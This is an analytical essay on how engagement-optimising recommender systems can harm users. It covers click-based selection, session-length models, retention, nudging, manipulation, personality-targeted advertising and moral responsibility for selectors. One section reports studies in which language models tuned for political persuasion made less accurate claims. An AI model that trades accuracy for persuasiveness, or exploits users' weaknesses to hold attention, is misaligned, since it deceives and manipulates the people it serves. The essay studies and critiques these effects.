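Across the whole catalogue, the correlation between click-through rate and benefit is high, at 0.78, and mild selection by clicks helps users. Strong selection picks only the ten items with the highest click-through rates, and these are the items for which the relation fails. An item can reach the top either by being good or by being good at attracting clicks, and in this catalogue the highest rates come from being good at attracting clicks. A recommender system that picks a handful of items out of millions selects far more strongly than this.

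The example also leaves out changes in the catalogue. Once publishers notice which titles do well, they write more like them, and the ten misleading videos become a hundred. Dishonest publishers have more titles to choose from than honest ones, who can use only true titles, so the most clickable titles will tend to be false more often than average.

Anwar and colleagues point out that an additional recommendation can do a user a lot of harm if she is easily tempted, contrary to the standard view that she can ignore it. One item with high temptation and low enrichment can displace every better option, including the ones outside the app. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the related case of users who can't make themselves leave.

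To see how much harm ranking by clicks could do, Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside activities. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, they ran 50 rounds with each of several ranking methods and added up the enrichment users got on and off the platform. The results depended on what the users would otherwise have been doing. When the outside activities were worse than the platform's items, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by ratings did. In their example, someone who would otherwise gamble online may ignore an enriching lecture but will watch a cat video, which keeps her from gambling. When the outside activities were better, as for a student with an exam to prepare for, tempting recommendations mainly kept users from those activities.

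The first result helps the defender's case, since it shows that clickable recommendations can help people even when the items are trivial. But the simulation can't show how common each case is. Its designers made most users highly susceptible to temptation and made enriching items slightly less tempting on average, which built in some conflict between what tempts users and what enriches them. They also think the model suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where a user takes in a post almost as soon as she sees it.

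Anwar and colleagues' own ranking method did better than every alternative in both cases. It recommends the item that leads to the most expected enrichment, accounting for the chance that the user turns it down and what she would do instead. When outside activities are valuable, this can mean recommending something rather dull. The method needs an estimate of how enriching those activities are, which engagement data can't provide. The researchers would get it from short surveys.

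### The defence from retention

Many operators would say that they don't have the goal criticized so far. Their managers care about whether people are still using the service in a year, and they reward clicks and replies because these are quicker to measure. On this view, the misleading videos also hurt the operator, since users who feel cheated eventually leave.

Good evidence supports this argument. In social media companies' experiments, users with feeds ranked by engagement consistently come back more than users with unranked feeds. The long-run gain in daily active users is typically between 1% and 9%, and the gain in time spent is at least 10%. However, some items that attract clicks reduce retention. Facebook lowers the ranking of headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, posts that beg for likes, and links to pages stuffed with advertisements. All of these attract plenty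 of engagement, but in most cases the company found in tests that showing fewer of them raised long-run retention.

Retention is better evidence of what users want than a click, because a user who opens the app the following week knows what she got from it last time and has had several days to try alternatives. If people keep returning to a ranked feed, and some of them would have left an unranked one, the ranked feed is probably giving many of them something they value.

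Retention still doesn't prove that users benefit, since smokers also keep buying cigarettes. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, three weeks of reduced use led to lower use afterwards, even though the services offered hadn't changed. If using an app today makes a person more likely to use it next month through habit alone, then a selector that increases today's engagement will also increase next month's retention, whether or not the user has benefited.

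The same experiment also shows that habit can explain only part of people's use. The paid group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and about two thirds of that time came back as soon as the payments ended, even though they had just had three weeks to find out whether they preferred life without the apps. Some of that return must reflect real value to users, and some the lack of self-control that the time limits revealed, but a retention figure combines the two.

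Retention also doesn't penalise everything that a user or her neighbours might object to. Showing fewer hateful or fiercely partisan posts often lowers retention, which suggests that such posts bring people back. People may also return to a service because their friends are there, even if all of them would be happier somewhere else. In that case, retention measures how hard it is for one person to leave without the others.

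### What personalised rankings are worth to shoppers

The best evidence that recommender systems benefit their users comes from online shops, where economists can estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid for something and what she did pay. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* uses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a uniform list of bestsellers with personalised rankings. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more. The study inferred from the rankings that the program gave some weight to profit. Personalised rankings nevertheless increased consumer surplus substantially, though Uğurel and Yabe note that the gains were uneven. One explanation is that a retailer that wants long-term growth has reason to keep its customers satisfied.

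However, economists estimate consumer surplus from what people search for and buy, on the assumption that these choices reflect what the products are worth to them. Such estimates can show that a ranking helps shoppers find what they will choose, but they can't support the second premise, because they assume it.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports evidence that depends less on what people choose in the moment. In an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber works, 9 million people saw either rankings based on their browsing history or a list of bestsellers, over two years from January 2020. Buyers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. People decide whether to return furniture after living with it for a while, so a fall in returns reflects something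 close to a considered judgement, which a click does not. However, people tend to think harder about furniture than about what to watch next, and a feed has no equivalent of a return for time they regret spending. The Wayfair result therefore supports the argument strongly for shops but much less elsewhere.

Even in shops, users get only part of the gain from recommendations. In a field experiment reported in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, Wan, Kumar and Li (2020) found that recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of a retailer's sales. The retailer got two thirds of it as extra revenue, and customers got the remaining third through lower prices. But a conflict of interest between a retailer and its customers need not make the customers worse off. Greminger constructed rankings to maximise a retailer's revenue, its number of transactions or its customers'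 welfare, and estimated that all three rankings would increase customers' welfare.

These estimates leave out how sellers respond. Kaye modelled hotel bookings and found that personalised recommendations would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion, if hotels kept their prices the same. But travellers who see hotels that suit them are willing to pay more, and once hotels adjust their prices, the gain turns into a loss.

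Calvano and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in a simulated market, where recommendations raised the value users could expect by up to 6% and prices by up to 16%. Users still tended to gain overall. More data about them helped them at first by improving the matches, but then hurt them as the price increases outweighed the improvement. When the program had to recommend the same products to everyone, prices fell, but users were worse off because the products suited them less well.

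## A model in which engagement rises while benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which *Management Science* later published, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan asked whether users could lose out even on a platform run only for their benefit. Unlike a retailer that gains from higher prices, the operator in their model has no interest in profit. But it sees only how long users stay, so it takes a longer session as the sign of a happier user.

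Kleinberg and colleagues compare this platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips and want more, or she may hope that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl, and a well-meaning host who assumes that she wants whatever she eats can make things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would be safer. A platform can do more harm than a host because it chooses from an immense catalogue, as if the host could engineer each chip to make guests eat as many as possible.

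### Two selves and four quantities

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects to lose to impulse. The user's benefit depends only on the reflective self's gains and losses.

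Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is moreishness, the chance that an item makes the user go on to the next one on impulse.

Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but each still costs W.

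### The two phases of a session

In the first phase of a session, the reflective self wants to be there. After each item, the chance that it has had enough is 1 − q, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If that chance is one in ten, the average is ten items. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the whole phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

The second phase is whatever the user watches after that. With probability p, the last item she wanted also hooks the impulsive self and leads to an unwanted one. That item leads to another with probability p, and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Each one costs W and brings nothing, so the phase costs pW/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives:

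benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula comes out negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both benefit and length are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, and that the operator can change only how moreish its content is:

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
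| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that tried these versions in order would see sessions grow from 10 items to 19 and count each change as an improvement, while the user lost nine tenths of her benefit. Just above p = 0.909, benefit turns negative and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. They see the same pattern when people announce they are deleting their accounts, since these people are often among the heaviest users.

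### What session length hides

When p is zero, the operator's assumption holds in the model. Benefit is then (v − W) times the length of the session, so users who stay longer because q has risen are better off. But sessions can also lengthen for other reasons. Starting from the top row of the table, an operator might raise q to about 0.93 by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions would then average 14 items and benefit would rise to 14. Raising p to 0.8 instead would also produce sessions averaging 14 items, but benefit would fall to 6.

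The value of the items, v, doesn't appear in the formula for session length, so raising v from 2 to 3 in the top row would double the user's benefit without changing the length of her sessions.

Even a complete record of session lengths would not solve the problem, because p and q affect length in the same way. Take two feeds with v = 3, one with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the other with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9. Both produce the same mix of short and long sessions, with an average of 14 items. But the feed with the higher q gives the user a benefit of 16, while the one with the higher p, which is more moreish, gives her 1. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a third-party browser plug-in that re-ranks the feed on the user's behalf. If it learned only from her behaviour, it too would promote whatever engaged her most.

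### When the longest session is not the best one

Content that is more moreish can also be better, since what grips the impulsive self may please the reflective one too. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3, with W and q as in the table. Benefit then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions last 12 items. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer while benefit falls, reaching zero at p = 0.95, where sessions last almost 30 items. An operator guided by session length would at first increase the benefit to users and then eliminate it, and nothing in the data would show where the decline began.

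Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions is not the content with the highest benefit, it either is more moreish or holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

The second way engagement can rise while benefit falls does not require an impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap could watch a short, clear video or a long series that covers the same ground. Suppose the short videos have v = 6 and q = 0.5, the series has v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and neither is moreish. On average, the user watches two of the short videos and gets a benefit of 10, or watches ten videos of the series and gets 5. She never loses control, and each part of the series is worth more to her than what she would otherwise be doing, so she may have nothing to regret. But she never finds out that two videos could have been enough. A tool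 that helps people stop when they want to would not help her.

A further theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a safe goal. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, the content with the longest sessions gives users nearly as much benefit as the best content. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v stays within 0.05 of 2, and users stay for ten items with the best content, choosing content for session length reduces their benefit by at most 1.1 out of about 10. Most of that loss comes from small differences in value, which add up over a session. The conditions must hold for everything the selector could choose, not just what it shows now, and an operator can't check them from session lengths.

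### Breaks, autoplay and the number of options

Mixing two kinds of content averages their values of p, q and v, so the model can predict what happens when a service inserts reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little value and little moreishness that hardly ever satisfies the user's interest. Suppose one item in ten becomes a break with v = 0, p = 0 and q = 1. In the feed with p = 0.9, sessions shrink from 19 items to about 15, and benefit rises from 1 to 4.6. In the feed with p = 0, the same breaks reduce benefit from 10 to 8.9, because they interrupt someone who was there by choice. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, an operator can infer that the content was probably moreish.

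Autoplay, by contrast, raises p by giving the reflective self fewer chances to step in. If a service introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip grows much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Videos embedded in other sites or messages work similarly, since the user starts watching without deciding to visit the service.

When the user picks the next video from a list, a longer list makes her more likely to find something good, but also more likely to see a thumbnail that appeals to her impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of appealing to it, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%. A platform that chooses the number of options to maximize session length will therefore tend to offer too many, though not always. In one of the paper's examples, a user who wants a single video benefits more from two options than from one, yet watches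 less, because she becomes choosier and sometimes leaves without watching anything.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after each session and comparing the answers with session length. Satisfaction eventually rises with length if q is greater than p, because most of a very long session then consists of items the user wanted, and eventually falls if p is greater. This comparison would distinguish the two feeds that produce identical session lengths, and it needs far fewer answers than a system that learns its rankings from surveys. Counting users who have left also helps, because a change that lengthens the remaining users' sessions may have driven others away.

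### Does the reflective self know best?

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so the pleasure of impulsive viewing has no value in it. Someone who values that pleasure can add it to the formula. If each unwanted item were worth 0.5, the benefit at p = 0.9 would be 5.5 instead of 1. If each were worth 1, equal to the value of the time it takes, moreishness would do no harm. The fall in benefit therefore depends on a judgement about what is good for people as well as on the mathematics.

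Users' reports suggest that they mind the unwanted part of a session. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the analysis included both, the coefficient for length halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. This would be expected if the harm lies in the second phase. However, the sample was small and consisted mostly of undergraduates. Participants also reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could have inflated both.

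Ahmed and colleagues also review earlier studies that fit the two phases. One study found that most regretted sessions began with a meaningful purpose and turned into mindless viewing partway through. Another analysed more than 34,000 phone screenshots and found this shift in about 60% of sessions.

### Can users foresee their lapses?

The sudden exit at p = 0.909 depends on the reflective self having a fair idea of what a visit will be worth, though it doesn't need to know p or q. Suppose instead that the user always expects to leave when she has had enough. She then expects a benefit of 10 however moreish the feed becomes, and keeps coming back. At p = 0.95 she stays for 29 items and ends up 9 points worse off than if she had never opened the app. Without foresight, she loses the protection that quitting gives her in the original model, and the operator loses its only sign that something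 is wrong.

Real users probably learn from experience, with mixed success. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who learn partly by habit and partly by planning. With a recommender that maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly got stuck in heavy use, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Few settled into moderate use. The researchers then added a second module, which earned rewards when users stayed away and penalties when they stayed too long. This reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether. Moderate use became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction. The simulation had built-in penalties for long sessions, so it can't show how often real users get stuck.

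A user with even more foresight might realise that her behaviour trains the selector and turn down tempting items to influence what it shows her next. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model in this direction. His example is someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer who distracts her. Refusing the singer costs her some enjoyment now and gets her better recommendations later. When other listeners' tastes pull the selector towards the singer, refusing pays off only if

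number of recommendations she looks ahead > b/(b − a)

where b is the value to her of the calm music and a, which is smaller, is the value of the singer. If b is 10 and a is 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead, and if a is 9, more than 10. Users who are less patient accept the singer and go on getting more of the same.

Shirali also shows that a button for signalling disinterest makes this easier, even though pressing it takes some effort. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as the calm music and the effort of pressing the button is 0.5, the threshold in the example with a = 8 falls from 5 to 3.25. The result optimistically assumes that the selector correctly interprets what users are doing, but it is a good argument for controls like X's "not interested" button.

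### Items that affect each other, and other places to go

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each item is an independent draw from the same pool, and that the selector doesn't adjust the feed during a session. An alternative version of the model allows for people tiring of the feed. Each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the reflective self leaves at its first chance after a certain point. That point comes earlier as the feed becomes more moreish. Average session length then rises in stretches with small drops between them, so an operator might get some warning before users quit. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also assumes that interest declines with extended use, and looks for times when suggesting a break would increase long-run engagement. Under that assumption, breaks can benefit the operator as well as the user.

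A selector that reacts during the session is more worrying. If it detects that the user has started to click on impulse and shows more of the same kind of content, p rises just when the reflective self wants to stop, and the second phase lasts longer than the formula predicts.

The model also has only one platform and a fixed W, although the value of a user's time elsewhere changes from hour to hour. With p = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the feed is worth 10.5 to her on a dull evening, when W is 0.5, and −8.5 the night before an exam, when W is 1.5. Ahmed and colleagues found more regret after sessions at night and after sessions that followed use of a productivity app, which suggests that what people give up matters to them. Anwar and colleagues note that the head of Netflix has counted sleep among its competitors.

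If the user closes one feed only to open another, W is what the second feed gives her, and a break from the first does her less good than the calculation above implies. Competition also puts pressure on a well-meaning operator, because if it lets her leave early, it may lose her to a less scrupulous service. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an invented example in which a user opens Instagram on 60% of days if her use is healthy and on 90% if she is addicted. Each day she stays away halves the chance that she opens it the next day, because a rival app may have hooked her in the meantime.

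### Could return visits separate the two selves?

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, accept that the record of a single session can't distinguish the two selves, but they object to modelling quitting as an all-or-nothing decision. In their model, a disappointing session makes the next visit less likely but doesn't rule it out. Moreish content strongly raises the chance of a return, but only briefly, while the effect of real value lasts longer. If that is true, the selector can estimate both effects from the timing of visits and rank items by the lasting one alone. In tests on synthetic data, this gave users much more benefit than ranking by engagement.

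Looking for lasting effects to identify value works only if impulse fades faster than value. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning whatever their last visit was like. If habits last for weeks, as they seemed to in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, researchers using this method would mistake them for value.

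## Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, the operator influences users only through the kind of content it supplies. A real recommender system can also make people sit through an advertisement, describe an item misleadingly, find them something they are glad to read, or put "most viewed" under a video. Burr and colleagues classify these kinds of steering as coercion, deception, trading and nudging, according to which part of the user's decision each acts on. All four concern a single decision, not lasting changes in what the user believes or wants.

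| Kind of steering | Part of the decision it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actions open to the user, or the conditions on them | An advertisement she can't skip |
| Deception | Her estimate of what an action will bring | Clickbait |
| Trading | The payoffs, through options that serve both her and the selector | An article that answers her question and earns a click |
| Nudging | The shortcuts she uses to choose | Placing an item first, or noting that her friends liked it |

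A user who can't skip an advertisement loses the option of watching the video straight away. Burr and colleagues also count it as coercion when a service demands personal data before letting anyone in.

A deceived user still chooses rationally, but on false premises. Suppose an answer to her question is worth 10 to her and a wasted visit is worth −2. If a headline leads her to expect an 80% chance of an answer, the click seems to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. If the real chance is 5%, the click is worth −1.4, and she would have scrolled past if she had known the real chance.

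In trading, the selector has a model of the user's utility but does not adopt it as its own goal. It serves the user's interests only when doing so helps to get the click. Burr and colleagues mention a site that must choose between recommending a free video and a paid one, when the two also bring in different advertising revenue.

Nudging comes from a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They call the way someone presents options "choice architecture", and a nudge is any feature of it that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. Standard examples are defaults, reminders, simpler forms and comparisons with neighbours. In a feed, the order of items uses people's tendency to look at the top first, and a friend's "like" uses their tendency to follow others, but neither misrepresents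 the item as clickbait does.

### Borderline cases

A German antitrust case in 2017 was about whether Facebook used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data. According to Burr and colleagues, regulators considered whether using people's fear of social isolation amounts to extortion, or whether the terms are an offer that anyone is free to reject. As with the unskippable advertisement, the user must do something else before she can have what she wants. But refusing Facebook's terms can have worse consequences than missing a video, since someone whose football team arranges its matches there may lose touch with the team. Coercion therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and depends as much on how the user's friends communicate as on the service itself.

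A headline can be accurate and still deceive readers by leading them to expect something the article doesn't contain. "Surgeon left clamp inside patient", above an article about exactly that, plays on readers' emotions but gives them what they expect, so it is a nudge. "Shark sighted off family beach", above a report of a harmless basking shark two miles out, is deceptive because most readers will expect a dangerous shark close to shore.

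Burr and colleagues treat personalised pricing as a form of trading. It can't be a nudge, because it changes what the user pays, but "trading" describes a discount better than a surcharge. Say a hotel room is worth £100 to a traveller and usually costs £70. A program that infers how much she wants it may show her a price of £95. She still gains £5 by booking, so both sides benefit, but she is £25 worse off than at the usual price. If she assumes everybody sees the same price, she is also acting on a false belief. Burr and colleagues cite a 2015 ProPublica report that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely to get a higher price from the Princeton Review, a tutoring company.

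Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". A feed that opens on the ranked tab, with the newest-first tab one tap away, meets this condition. If switching took six menus and the setting lapsed every week, the operator would in effect be making users give up time for the option, which is closer to coercion. There is no exact point at which a default stops being a nudge, though an operator could learn something by counting the people who start to change a setting and give up.

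### What a click leaves out

To decide such cases, an observer must know what the user expected, what else she could have done and what she would have lost by refusing. A selector that learns only from clicks has none of this information. Suppose it offers a user a report on the bus route she takes to work and, on another evening, a story about a quarrel between two singers, labelled "trending near you". She has a 20% chance of clicking on each. The selector assigns both the same expected reward, although the bus report was a good trade and the quarrel may have exploited her weakness for whatever other people are looking at.

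The exploitation can happen without anyone intending it. A program that tries many arrangements and keeps the ones that get clicks can find an effective nudge by chance. It then uses that nudge more often and collects more clicks, which it treats as further evidence that the nudge works. Burr and colleagues worry that this loop promotes the most compelling items over the most relevant ones.

An operator can measure the effect of a "trending" label by showing the same item with and without the label to randomly chosen users. Any difference in clicks is due to the label, but the experiment doesn't show whether the label nudged users or informed them. Things that many people watch are sometimes good, so users may reasonably treat the label as a recommendation. To separate the two explanations, the operator would need evidence from outside the click log, such as whether people who chose the item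 because of the label were later as pleased with it as those who chose it without one.

### Messages matched to personality

A selector can also learn which nudges work on which people. In 2018 the most prominent evidence came from three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) that messages matched to people's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

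Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted people by their Likes, the pages and topics they had marked as interests. The researchers used a separate database of millions of users' Likes and personality questionnaire scores to pick the Likes most typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and of introverts, such as "Stargate". In the first campaign, they showed both audiences advertisements written for extraverts and others written for introverts. The second campaign did the same with openness to experience, a taste for novelty over convention. The third compared a game company's standard message with one written for its mostly introverted audience.

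| Product | People reached | Clicks with a matching message | Purchases or installs with a matching message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | No difference | 1.54 times as likely |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 1.38 times as likely | 1.31 times as likely |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 1.30 times as likely | 1.15 times as likely |

The 40% figure therefore does not describe all 3.5 million people. The campaign that supplied most of them showed no effect on clicks. Its effect on sales is based on 390 purchases, 238 after matching advertisements and 152 after mismatched ones, in groups of about 1.6 million people each. That is roughly one extra sale for every 19,000 people. The 40% comes from the crossword app, where about 1.5% of people clicked on a matching advertisement and 1.1% on a mismatched one. Burr and colleagues took the results as clear evidence that a selector can "significantly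 control" users' behaviour. That claim is too strong, because more than 98% of people did not respond to the advertisements, though an advertiser with millions of viewers may still find the method worthwhile.

The published criticism of the study's design was that Facebook did not assign people to advertisements at random. Its program looked for the users in each audience who were most likely to respond, and one person could receive both kinds of message. If the program happened to find keener shoppers for the matching advertisements, sales would have risen even if personality had no effect. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agree that such programs can threaten field studies, but consider them unlikely to explain this pattern of results.

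Facebook has since introduced tools meant to compare advertisements fairly. Braun and Schwartz (2024) examined such tests on several platforms. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that the platforms still choose which users see each advertisement based on its content, so the tests do not separate the effect of the message from the choice of audience.

Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018), in *Psychological targeting*, argue that the findings refute the case for the method. According to SmartCompany's *No guarantee of higher click-through rates*, Sharp objected that click-through rates in the largest campaign were below the Facebook average of about 0.9%, and that the most-clicked advertisement was written for extraverts but clicked by more introverts than extraverts. The low rates matter for profits but not for the comparison between matching and mismatched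 messages. His second objection is correct for clicks, and a selector rewarded for clicks would have favoured the mismatch. But introverts who saw the extraverted advertisement also bought the least, making 62 purchases from 2,710 clicks, while extraverts who saw it made 117 purchases from 2,573 clicks.

### Tailored messages from language models

Language models can now write a separate message for every user at very little cost, and some studies find that such tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written iPhone advertisements as more effective when the message suited their extraversion or openness. With the extraverted message, participants said they would pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion, but they did not actually pay for it.

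*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donations from tailored and generic appeals in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Tailoring may therefore backfire if the selector is wrong about a user.

The largest test suggests that tailoring adds little to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the opinions of 76,977 British adults moved on a 100-point scale after they discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others were also trained on demographic and political details. On average, this personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point. Telling the model to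 focus on facts and evidence did much more, raising the average shift from 8.34 points with a basic instruction to 10.60.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In Burr and colleagues' terms, the main danger in these conversations was closer to deception than to a nudge aimed at someone's personality. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, likewise found that AI had little advantage in tailoring advertisements to personality. When the AI and human experts both wrote for a particular personality, participants preferred the AI's advertisements 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. When both used general appeals, such as authority or the opinion of the majority, participants preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time.

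Newer models could still have larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from May 2025 and earlier, and found that persuasion grew by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use one message for everybody, and *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence on tailoring as divided. Unlike these experiments, a feed can try thousands of nudges on the same person and keep the ones that work.

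### Do nudges reduce autonomy?

Even a nudge that leaves the user no worse off may wrong her by interfering with her autonomy, her ability to govern her own behaviour. Burr and colleagues base one version of this argument on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that autonomy requires a person's actions to fit her higher-order desires, meaning her desires about which desires to act on. A user may want to watch another clip but also want not to act on that desire tonight. She has to reflect to find out whether a desire is one she wants to act on. Many nudges reduce her autonomy because they work through quick, automatic responses, before she reflects. A selector that learns which nudges work on her can do this more effectively than a government that sends everyone the same letter.

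Sunstein replies that some nudges make choices better informed. A note that an article is five years old gives the reader a useful fact, and asking her whether she trusts an alarming story before she shares it may lead her to reflect when she otherwise wouldn't have. Thaler and Sunstein also point out that options are always arranged in some way, so nobody can avoid nudging altogether.

Because nudges are unavoidable, arranging options can't be wrong in itself, but it doesn't follow that all arrangements are equally acceptable. A feed has to be in some order, but not necessarily the one that best exploits a particular reader's habits. Some critics also reject prompts to reflect, because they think such prompts fail to treat people as already capable of reasoning.

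The original argument also requires too much reflection, since nobody reflects on every choice. A reader who asks a service to put long articles first on Sundays, because she knows she would otherwise read gossip, is no less autonomous when she opens the top one without thinking. Sunstein allows for this when he says that some nudges help people "who choose not to choose". Her autonomy seems to depend on whether she would approve of the influence if she thought about it. Other philosophers define autonomy by the real opportunities a person has. By that standard, a recommendation for an evening class she had never heard of can increase her autonomy, even if a nudge drew her attention to it.

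Burr and colleagues suggest assessing a nudge's effects on autonomy and utility separately, which gives four combinations. The note about the old article can increase both. A well-chosen default restricts autonomy, in their view, but may leave the user better off, while browsing the full catalogue can do the reverse. Their example of reducing both is a "coercive or deceptive nudge", which by their own definitions is not a nudge. A better example is an episode that starts automatically at midnight when the viewer had meant to go to bed.

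### Hypernudges and manipulation

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, treats big data as a way of regulating behaviour by design. She introduced the term for a system of nudges that keeps changing in response to what each person does. A pre-ticked box on a printed form, by contrast, is the same for everyone and does not change until somebody reprints the form. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* presents Yeung's concern as one about freedom. The idea also weakens the defence that nudging is unavoidable. Options must be arranged somehow, but the arrangement does not have to readjust every time the user resists.

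In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) focus on the quality of the influence rather than the technique. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They consider its harm to autonomy deeper than the money it can cost people. A related article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), begins with a report that Facebook allowed advertisers to reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Such an advertisement could be manipulative even if it were accurate and identical for every teenager who saw it.

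Hypernudging and manipulation overlap, but either can occur without the other. A navigation app that reorders routes as the driver ignores its suggestions adapts continually, but it does so openly and exploits no weakness. A fixed layout that hides the cancel button where tired people will miss it can be manipulative even though it doesn't adapt to anyone. A feed that detects when a user is lonely and uses those moments to keep her scrolling is both a hypernudge and, by Susser and colleagues' definition, manipulative.

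A notice that says "we personalise your feed" is unlikely to protect users much from exploitation. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments with political advertisements that either matched or did not match participants' openness to experience. The matching advertisements kept their persuasive advantage even when participants knew they were being targeted. One reading is that exploiting people's weaknesses harms them even when it is not secret. Another is that a general warning still hides the important part, which is the particular weakness an advertisement uses.

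### Who is answerable

A recommender system that has learned to show quarrels to lonely people has no concept of loneliness, and its engineers may not know what it has learned. The words "targeting" and "exploiting" can therefore mislead, because they suggest that someone intended the result. This raises the question of who is morally responsible for it, which is separate from legal liability.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a program can be a moral agent without a mind. It must be able to respond to its environment, change its state without outside prompting, and change the rules by which it does so. A selector arguably meets all three conditions, since it registers clicks, chooses items and updates its model. On their account, its actions are morally good if they all stay within a threshold that people set for their observable effects,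 and evil if any of them crosses it.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. As Burr and colleagues explain it, people can hold a program accountable by repairing, removing or deleting it, but the program is not responsible in the sense of deserving reward or punishment. This distinction is useful in practice because an operator or regulator can withdraw a harmful selector without first proving that anyone meant harm.

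*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* raises the objection that accountability presupposes consciousness, because praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame. On this view, deleting a selector is maintenance rather than censure. Burr and colleagues add that many animals meet the same conditions, although people do not normally consider them moral agents. Floridi and Sanders accept this and count animals as moral agents. Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts "moral factors", things that affect moral outcomes without being agents. This keeps attention on the selector's effects and avoids the dispute about minds.

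What happens to the operator matters more than the choice of words. Burr and colleagues mention that society might censure a selector without acting against the company that runs it. The company could then delete the model, train another with the same reward and get much the same behaviour.

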